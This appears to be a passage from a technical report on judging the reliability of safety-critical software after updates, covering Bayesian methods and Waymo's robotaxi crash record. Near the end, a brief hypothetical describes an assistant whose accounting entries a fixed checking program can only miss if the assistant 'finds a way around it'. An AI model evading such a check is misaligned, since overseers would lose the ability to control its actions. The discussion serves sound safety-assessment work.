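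The estimate also depends on how finely the observer sorts the cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop-sign pole with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should go once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign around. If the observer classifies both as "person beside a stop sign", whichever comes second will not count as new. Koopman argues that such combinations of ordinary things make the number of unusual situations practically infinite. He also warns that retraining may not correct a known problem, so situations of a kind testers have already seen may keep causing failures.

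A more basic problem arises when new kinds keep being created, because the order of the cases then matters. Suppose a software assistant starts using a new kind of tool after every 100 tasks, and uses each one several times soon after it first appears. After 1,000 tasks it has introduced ten kinds, but probably no more than one of them has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the rate of new kinds is probably at most 0.1%, while the true rate is 1%. The estimate would be about right if each new tool appeared only once and they arrived at a steady pace. It would be too low if the pace increased, which could easily happen in an open-ended system that builds new tools out of old ones. Even a correct estimate of how often new kinds appear does not measure how dangerous they are.

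### When a system affects its own test

Some systems also influence their operational profile, the mix of situations they meet. Suppose an office gives an assistant 90% easy tasks, on which it fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% hard tasks, on which it fails 2% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.29%. Because of this good record, the staff give it more hard tasks, until these make up half the total. The overall failure rate rises to 1.05%, although the assistant's failure rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

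Developers can create a similar dependence by fixing a system until it passes a fixed set of tests. If the system has 100 faults and the tests can reveal 60 of them, it will eventually pass every test and still have 40 faults. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox. Passing the same tests again is not new evidence, because the developers used those tests to decide when to stop. A system that learns from its tests can have the same problem without anyone editing the code.

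Feedback can also make one outcome depend on the last. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a simple model to find out how much this matters. Let x be the probability that any given test fails, and let d be the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n tests without a failure is

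(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − d)x / (1 − x))^(n−1).

If d equals x, a failure doesn't make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − x)^n. If d is 1, every outcome repeats the one before. The chance of a clean record is then 1 − x no matter how many tests are run, so n tests provide no more evidence than one.

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so such a record would be good evidence that a system's true failure rate is below 1%. If d is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the chance of a clean record rises to 73%. If d is 1, it is 99%. The model still assumes a constant failure rate x, so a system whose rate drifts as it learns would depart even further from the standard calculation.

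In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons to expect runs of failures. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car to make several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. They also found that a long record without failures can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, and that a record with a few failures is sometimes more reassuring.

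In a simplified example, more clean tests can make an assessor less confident that a system is reliable. The assessor starts out 99% sure that the tests are independent and that the system fails once in 10,000 tests on average. The remaining 1% covers the possibility that the first test has a 10% chance of failing and every later test repeats its outcome. After 1,000 clean tests, both explanations fit the record about equally well, so the assessor is still about 99% confident in the reliable system. After 100,000 clean tests, the reliable system would have had only a 0.005% chance of producing such a record, compared with 90% for the unreliable one, and confidence in the reliable system drops to about 0.5%. A single failure partway through would have ruled out the unreliable system, since its outcomes never change. Few assessors would hold exactly these beliefs, but the example shows why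 a suspiciously perfect record might lead them to check whether the tests were independent.

### Changes that do little harm

Old evidence keeps much of its value when engineers can put an upper limit on how much a change raises the failure rate. If they can show that a new release fails at most twice as often as the old one, the bound on its failure rate is twice the old bound. 550 million death-free miles with the old release would then support the same claim about the new release as 275 million death-free miles with the new release itself. An update to the cabin display that has no effect on the driving software would need no such adjustment. But knowing that an update affects only 0.1% of miles is not enough, because those miles could contain most of the failures.

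An analyst can also account for a change in the mix of conditions if the tests covered all of them and the new mix is known. Suppose a car fails once per 100 million miles on dry roads and five times on wet roads. If wet roads increase from 10% of its miles to 30%, its overall rate rises from 1.4 to 2.2 failures per 100 million miles. Waymo makes a similar adjustment to the human crash rates in its comparisons, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot yet do this for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. It also cannot draw any conclusion about driving in snow, because its current cities get too little of it.

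An independent safeguard can provide protection even when the main system changes a lot. Koopman's 2018 slides describe a design with two parts, a doer and a checker. The doer can be a machine-learning system that nobody fully trusts. The checker is a simpler conventional program that keeps the doer within conditions known to be safe. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 miles and the checker misses one such choice in 10,000. The combined failure rate is 1 per 100 million miles. If an update makes the doer choose dangerously ten times as often, the rate rises to 10 per 100 million miles, provided that the checker catches the new mistakes equally well. If the checker was not built to recognize them, the rate could be much higher.

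Seat belts and airbags are safeguards of this kind. Bishop points out that driverless cars will still have them, which is partly why he counts crashes instead of deaths. But they protect the people inside the car and do little for a pedestrian.

Remote assistants, who help robotaxis in confusing situations, are not fully independent of the car's software. Koopman explains that the car first has to detect that it needs help, and that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training. If an update makes a car more confident, it may more often fail to request help when it needs it, even though the assistants and their procedures haven't changed.

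## Methods for carrying old evidence over to a changed system

Engineers can seldom prove that an update at most doubles a failure rate. More often they have good reasons to believe, with some doubt, that it made the system better or at least no worse. Restarting the count from zero ignores those reasons, yet the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object to this rule. They consider the old record still relevant after a small change, only "a little less so", because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. It is hard to calculate how much less relevant the record becomes.

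### Reliability growth models

Software reliability growth models, which date from the early 1970s, use the operating time between successive failures, which tends to increase as developers remove faults. Extending this trend by one step gives an estimate of the latest version's failure rate before anyone has tested it, provided that the latest fix helped about as much as the earlier ones suggest.

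Butler and Finelli tried the approach on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the programmers removed bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures implies that each fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. If the line continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet Butler and Finelli's requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. But the last one would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take an average of 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

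The fitted line was also an optimistic guess. It predicts that the next fix alone will reduce the failure rate by a factor of 12, but the last three steps in the data together reduced it by a factor of only 3.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two steps.

Growth models are more useful for frequent events. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which human drivers took over from the software 528 times. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month. The models gave different results, and most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

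The researchers corrected this bias by recalibration, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened. If a model repeatedly gave a 30% chance that the next takeover would come within a certain distance, and the takeover came within that distance half the time, the analyst can treat the model's future 30% as 50%. After recalibration, most of the models gave similar predictions, with an even chance that the software would drive the next 7,000 to 8,000 miles without a takeover.

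Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A model that has predicted very well so far can still be wrong about the latest update, and its users will not find out until the next failure. If an update made takeovers ten times as frequent, the next one would probably come within about 750 miles. But if an update raised the death rate from 1 to 10 per 100 million miles, the fleet would drive 10 million miles, on average, before the first death.

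Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say that trusting a growth model for safety would require a sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable. They describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". They think the model's forecasts could still be a source of prior beliefs, which an assessor would then combine with the new version's own record. Even for this, an analyst would have to check that the model's 99% confidence statements had been right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely done.

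### Conservative Bayesian inference

Combining prior beliefs with a test record normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has the evidence to specify one for a new car, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on which curve they chose. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice because it requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend.

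For example, Zhao and colleagues' requirement of 69 million death-free miles is based on two prior beliefs. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and also believes that no car can have fewer than one death per 10^15 miles, since tires and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many prior distributions fit both beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence given the observed record.

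Let ε be the failure rate set as the goal, θ the confidence that the car meets it, and p the limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. For a record without failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. It puts θ exactly at ε because, of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p because, of all the rates that violate the limit, this one makes a clean record most likely. Any weight between ε and p would count in the car's favor, so the worst prior has none there. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the car is within the limit is

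θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is one hundredth of that. A car that meets the goal of ε has a 99.3% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car just over the limit of p has a 47.1% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047. The first is 95% of their sum.

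The answer is the lowest that these beliefs and this record allow. However long the record, the method never supports a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief in anything better. The worst prior also depends on the question, because the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives an answer that is too optimistic.

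### The belief that a change did no harm

Regulators already accept informal arguments for a new system's safety based on an old one's. In the United States, a medical device maker can get simplified approval by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that a system be at least as safe after a change as before it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this idea as a probability, which is the assessor's confidence, not necessarily 100%, that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

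Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an old protection system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand is 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a replacement that always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. But no number of tests will bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor also hasn't ruled out that both systems fail on one demand in 1,000. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much more reliable than that. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests of the replacement reduce the worst case to 0.0037%.

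Littlewood and colleagues also found that a seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, then update it with the new tests. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure is 26 in a million, but the shortcut gives only about 9 in a million. The shortcut assumes that if the old system was bad, the new one is equally bad, and failure-free tests quickly rule out a bad system. But the new system might be better than a bad old one and still be mediocre, and mediocre systems are harder to rule out because they pass more tests.

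Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of belief to count miles from before and after an update. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is again 90% confident that it met its goal. Let φ be the confidence that the new version is no worse. The worst prior now divides the assessor's belief among three cases:

- Both versions meet the goal, with weight φ + θ − 1.
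- Both versions are just over the limit, with weight 1 − θ.
- The old version was almost perfect and the update pushed the new one just over the limit, with weight 1 − φ.

The miles driven with the old version are evidence that the two versions are not both unsafe, since an unsafe old version would have had a better than even chance of a death by now. But they don't help rule out that the update made a safe system unsafe, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same clean record. Only miles driven with the new version can reduce that doubt.

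The table shows how many death-free miles the new version needs for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The middle column gives the result of the same formula with no old miles.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles without an old record | New miles after 69 million old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | none |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
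| 80% | 194 million | about 170 million |

At 99% confidence, the old record saves 60 million miles, so an old mile is worth almost as much as a new one. About 93 million old miles would be enough for the claim without any driving by the new version. At 80%, the same record saves only about 20 million miles. Driving more with the old version would not help much, because the old record alone could not raise confidence in the new version above 78%, however many miles it covered.

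An assessor who ignored the old version and was directly 90% confident that the new one met the goal would need only 69 million miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, their assessor needs 170 million because they lack that direct confidence and believe only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which probably met the goal.

Salako and colleagues point out that none of the assessor's stated beliefs rules out an almost perfect version that an update makes unsafe, though they expect readers to object that the case is contrived. They also tried adding beliefs. In one variation, the assessor is equally confident that the new version meets the goal. In another, confidence in the improvement is the same whether the old version was good or bad. These additions often reduced the testing needed, but in every variation a long enough clean record for the old version lowered confidence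 in the new one, because such a record fits an almost perfect old version better than one that merely met its goal.

They also found that modest confidence in an update can add very little. If the assessor is 90% sure that each version meets its goal, the worst case is the same whether confidence in the improvement is 50% or 80%. The old record gets more weight only when that confidence is above 90%.

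### From winter to summer

A change of season is a favorable test of the method because the software stays the same and outside data describe the change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has worked in a city through autumn and winter and will continue there in spring and summer. They count scenarios (traffic situations as they unfold over time) instead of miles. In their example, conditions such as rain or poor visibility make 14% of scenarios adverse in winter and 9% in summer. They use this difference to justify 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer.

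The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with 80% confidence that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, or about eight winter scenarios for each summer one.

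The benefit of more winter driving also levels off, because it cannot show whether summer is no worse. Confidence therefore approaches a ceiling that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. The old evidence is discounted considerably even though the car and city are unchanged and the new season looks easier. A company would still save some testing, which matters when each clean scenario is expensive to collect.

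The 90% is a judgment, since no formula derives it from 14% and 9%. Suppose the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 100,000. Its failure rate would then fall from about 15 per 100,000 scenarios in winter to 10 in summer. But if summer also brings crowds of cyclists in 0.5% of scenarios, and the car fails in one in 50 of those, the rate would rise to about 20. The share of adverse scenarios would still have fallen, because nobody had listed crowds of cyclists as adverse.

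Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The equations from 2020 can already handle a new version, so the greater obstacle is finding a justified value for φ. Decades of weather records describe the coming summer fairly well, but there is no comparable record of what next month's update will do.

### When the record lacks detail

Even a cautious calculation can go wrong if the old record omits how the system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that checks each action a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Some logs record which error occurred, and others record only that one did.

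If the record contains no errors, the missing detail makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor has made enough correct decisions for 95% confidence in some limit and makes its first error on the next one, and they ask how many more correct decisions it needs to regain that confidence. After about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows only that an error occurred would ask for roughly 10 billion more, while an equally cautious assessor who knows what kind of error it was would ask for about 10 trillion. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten such decisions a second, would need about 12 days to make 10 billion decisions and 32 years to make 10 trillion.

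The kind of error matters because a good monitor might sometimes raise false alarms but almost never miss a danger. A single missed danger would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can't draw that conclusion and treats the error as bad luck. If the assessor believes that a good monitor's chance of making one kind of error could be zero, no finite number of correct decisions restores the confidence lost after such an error.

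This does not contradict the guarantee that conservative Bayesian inference gives the lowest justified confidence, because the guarantee covers only the evidence and model the assessor uses, and here the assessor has left something out. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of errors that could have produced the total and reporting the lowest result.

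They say that their results apply only between significant updates, such as retraining the monitor or changing the threshold at which it intervenes. A changed threshold also shows why "no worse" needs a precise definition. Suppose the old monitor raised 90 false alarms and missed 10 dangers per million decisions, while the new one raises 50 false alarms and misses 50 dangers. The new monitor is no worse by total errors, which are still 100 per million, but it misses five times as many dangers.

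### What can justify the belief

These methods therefore depend on how confident an assessor can be that a change did no harm. The most direct evidence is a developer's history with similar changes. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates do harm takes about 300 comparable, harmless updates, or 25 years of monthly updates. The developer must also be able to recognize a harmful update. Detecting a doubling of the human death rate with reasonable certainty would take roughly 800 million miles for each release. In practice, the history will have to come from more frequent, less serious failures, which updates may not affect in the same way as deaths.

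For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. At 50% confidence, very little of the old evidence in the car example above would carry over, and no old record could raise confidence in the new version above 44% without new miles.

Other arguments depend on how the system is built or tested. Salako and colleagues consider adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only trigger the safe action, the new system fails dangerously only in situations where the old one did too, so its failure rate cannot be higher. The remaining doubts are practical, such as whether the engineers connected the monitor correctly. This is about as strong as such arguments get, but it applies only if the system behind the monitor stays unchanged.

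Stress testing can justify the belief in a similar way. If testers present difficult kinds of situations more often than they occur in real use, and the system's chance of failure within each kind is the same in testing and in use, its overall failure rate should be lower in use. The argument fails if the testers misjudged which situations are difficult or left out a kind that occurs in real use. Littlewood and colleagues mention the guidance equipment of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

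A system that keeps inventing new behavior weakens most of these arguments. For example, if an assistant writes its own software tools, its history of successful tools is relevant to the next one only if the next one is of a similar kind. Tests of its old tools can show that they still work, but not whether the assistant will use a new tool where an old one would have been safer. Stress tests cannot include kinds of situations that the assistant has not yet created.

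Small doubts also accumulate. If each of 100 changes independently has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all of them are harmless is only 37%. Later improvements may make up for an earlier mistake, so the assistant could still end up better than it started. But the assessor would need evidence of those improvements, and the assistant may change again before anyone has collected it. Companies that release a few updates a year have time to put each one into limited use first and expand that use as safe operation justifies it, as *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes.

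A reliability argument holds up best under new behavior when it relies on a part of the system that does not change. Suppose the assistant keeps a company's accounts, and a fixed program rejects any entry that leaves the books unbalanced. However many tools the assistant invents, an unbalanced entry can get through only if the program is faulty or the assistant finds a way around it. Engineers can examine both possibilities without predicting the tools, and can then be highly confident that new tools will not lead to more unbalanced books. The program gives them no such confidence that a new tool will pay the right supplier, because a payment to the wrong one still balances.

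## What the crash records of robotaxi fleets show

Applying old evidence to a new release requires some reason to believe that updates seldom do harm. Waymo's crash record is the best public evidence for this, because the company kept changing its software and expanding to new places as the record grew. The latest figures, announced on September 24 (Waymo, 2026), run through June 2026 and cover 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Compared with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

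### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. The figures for human drivers start from police crash reports and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits these figures to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the right figure to compare with a robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

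Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The adjusted rate is 3.77 per million miles, which implies about 2.56 before the adjustment. Compared with the unadjusted rate, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious injury benchmarks for underreporting.

Finally, Waymo adjusts for location by dividing each city into small map cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. This is one reason the human injury rate it uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

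Waymo omits crashes in which nothing touched its own car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison with human drivers even, but it leaves out some of the harm that human drivers and Waymo's cars cause.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The institute began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. It dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because they were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving.

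Researchers read the operators' accounts of the other 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, a reduction of 68% (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

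Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles, while Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives 3.84 crashes per million miles and a 67% reduction, so the mix of cities barely affects the total.

The results for individual cities vary much more. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from severity, since the IIHS reduction there is 76% when only injury crashes count. The benchmarks also differ. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, and has 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is more than three times as high, even before adjusting for unreported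 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars were then driving roughly within San Francisco County. If the county's dense streets are as dangerous as Waymo's model implies, a regional average understates the crash rate of human drivers there. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the validity of a crashes-per-mile comparison also depends on the benchmark, geography and operating domain. Waymo has the lower crash rate under either benchmark, but the size of the difference in San Francisco is much less certain.

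### Why Austin decides nothing

Waymo drove only 555,000 miles in Austin during the IIHS study and had two crashes. At the human rate there of 3.48 crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 0.555 × 3.48 = 1.93 crashes over the same distance.

If the expected number of crashes is m, the chance of exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, which is called the Poisson distribution. For m = 1.93, the chance of two or more crashes is

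1 − e^(−1.93) × (1 + 1.93) = 57%.

Over the 555,000 miles Waymo drove in Austin, a fleet with a crash rate 68% below the human rate would average 0.62 crashes, and would have two or more about 13% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's true rate there runs from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate. Even zero crashes would not have shown, at 95% confidence, that Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin, because a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

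More driving resolved the question for injury crashes. By June 2026, Waymo's cars in Austin had been in 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. That is about 11 crashes where human drivers would have had 68. Atlanta now has a similar shortage of data for severe crashes. Waymo (2026) reported in a June post that its cars there had driven 5.4 million miles without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have no such crashes over that distance 30% of the time.

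### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often carry no one between trips, so a crash can't injure an occupant. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a November analysis of crashes from all operators, found that someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless crashes with people in the car, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the human and overall driverless injury rates.

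Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag comparison is a good answer because it shows the same 82% reduction. As a rough check, multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 44/28 gives about 1.05 crashes per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark.

The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers. Insurance claims offer a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury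 claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of latest-generation cars. These figures come from work with the insurer Swiss Re and do not depend on police reports.

Another concern is that operators write the crash accounts themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Teoh and colleagues relied on these accounts when they found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but Jang reached a similar conclusion from the contact points alone. In the more severe rear-end crashes, robotaxis struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

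Analysts have objected that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Using human crashes from the same areas makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show that the result holds on other roads. Like Waymo, IIHS left out freeways, where human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes.

### A stable record through many changes

Waymo's results have changed little, which is the best argument against treating each release as a new, untested system. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. The Washington Times (2024) reported a 73% reduction when Waymo opened its safety hub that September, after its mileage had more than tripled. The reduction was 82% in each of the hub's three most recent editions, which run through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026.

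Waymo emphasized this consistency in its June post. Since the previous analysis, the company had joined its Bay Area service zones, begun serving airports and collected enough data in Atlanta for a statistical comparison. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said the similar results across locations strengthened the conclusions. Teoh and colleagues compared their 68% with earlier estimates of 64% and 55%, and concluded that Waymo was maintaining its level of safety as its technology and operating domain changed.

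However, successive editions of the hub are bound to look similar because each includes all the earlier miles. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 78%. Subtracting one edition's crash counts from the next edition's gives a better test. The counts can be calculated from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, both of which Waymo publishes. In June, the 841 avoided crashes were 82.12% of the total expected of human drivers, so that total was 1,024 and Waymo's was 183.

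| Period | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 666 | 82% |
| Added in the March 2026 edition | 49.9 million | 34 | 197 | 83% |
| Added in the June 2026 edition | 50.7 million | 27 | 161 | 83% |

The reduction in crashes was as large over the newest miles as over the older ones. With 27 crashes, the last row has a 95% interval of about 76% to 89% for the reduction, which rules out a doubling of the crash rate that lasted all quarter. The subtraction is approximate, since the March edition added Atlanta's earlier miles and Waymo may have revised older figures. The human total also rose by less in the last quarter than in the one before, although the mileage was similar. Either the new miles were on safer streets or Waymo revised its benchmark.

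All three editions imply the same total of three crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars therefore had none in the last 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20. Some could still be added, because Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report.

These results are evidence against a strict rule that restarts the count with every update. If Waymo's updates often made its cars much more dangerous, the quarterly injury figures would probably show it. But the changes were gradual. Only 6% of the miles added in the June edition were in Atlanta, and the rest were in areas where Waymo had already driven for more than a year.

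### What the stable record says about the next release

One explanation for the stability is that Waymo has a good process for developing, testing and approving software. If so, the crash record is evidence about that process, and each release is one sample of what it produces. An assessor could then expect the next release to resemble the earlier ones, even with no miles driven on it.

An assessor deciding whether to trust a company's next release needs to know how much its releases vary, and especially how bad the worst ones are. Imagine one company whose releases all have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and another where 19 releases in 20 have a rate of 0.5 and the remaining one has a rate of 3.9, slightly worse than human drivers. Both companies average 0.67 over the long run, so the assessor can't tell them apart from the average alone.

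Waymo's quarterly figures are of limited help here. A release with a rate of 3.9 would have caused more than 60 injury crashes if it had driven the whole fleet for a month, so no such release can have been in service that long during the first half of 2026. But if releases are monthly, that period covers only six of them, and the second company would have a 74% chance of getting through six months without a bad release. Shorter problems are harder to detect. A release that doubled the injury rate for two weeks would add about five crashes to a normal quarterly total of about 34, which already varies by about six from chance alone.

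Extending the inference to new cities is even harder. Even if five cities were a random sample and all went well, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next would go badly would be 45%. The cities are not a random sample, because Waymo chose where to go and in what order. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

The process itself also has to stay the same. A record from years of cautious expansion is weaker evidence if the company begins to approve releases faster, makes larger changes or loses the people who caught problems. Outsiders cannot easily check for such changes. Waymo's public data divide its miles by location but not by software release, and other operators do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president,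 David Harkey, said that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

The missing mileage also makes it hard to tell whether a stable record is normal for robotaxi companies. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the IIHS data, but without its mileage nobody can compare its crash rate with Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Companies that have such failures stop adding miles, so the longest records tend to come from companies that did well.

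### Deaths and failures without a crash

Waymo still has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the roads studied, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, a fleet would have about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so unless some police reports are still missing, between zero and three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes only 0.25% of the time, but three or fewer 15% of the time. Even a clear result would describe the average of many software releases.

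Waymo offers simulations as evidence in the meantime. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each simulation with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but they cannot show whether a software update has introduced a new kind.

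Other failures never enter the crash record. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), which noted that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo points out that it counts a crash if another vehicle hits one of its cars after it stops in the road. If nobody hits the car, the delay does not affect Waymo's crash rate, and neither does passing a stopped school bus, entering a flooded street or driving into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. An update could make any of these failures more common while the injury rate stayed 82% below the human rate.

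## Recalls caused by new software and new conditions

Failures that never enter the crash record can still lead to a recall. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to NHTSA and give a dated account of how it was discovered. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. Waymo filed three such recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, each after a different kind of change.

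| Recall | Vehicles | System covered | Most likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | From the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release | Regression |
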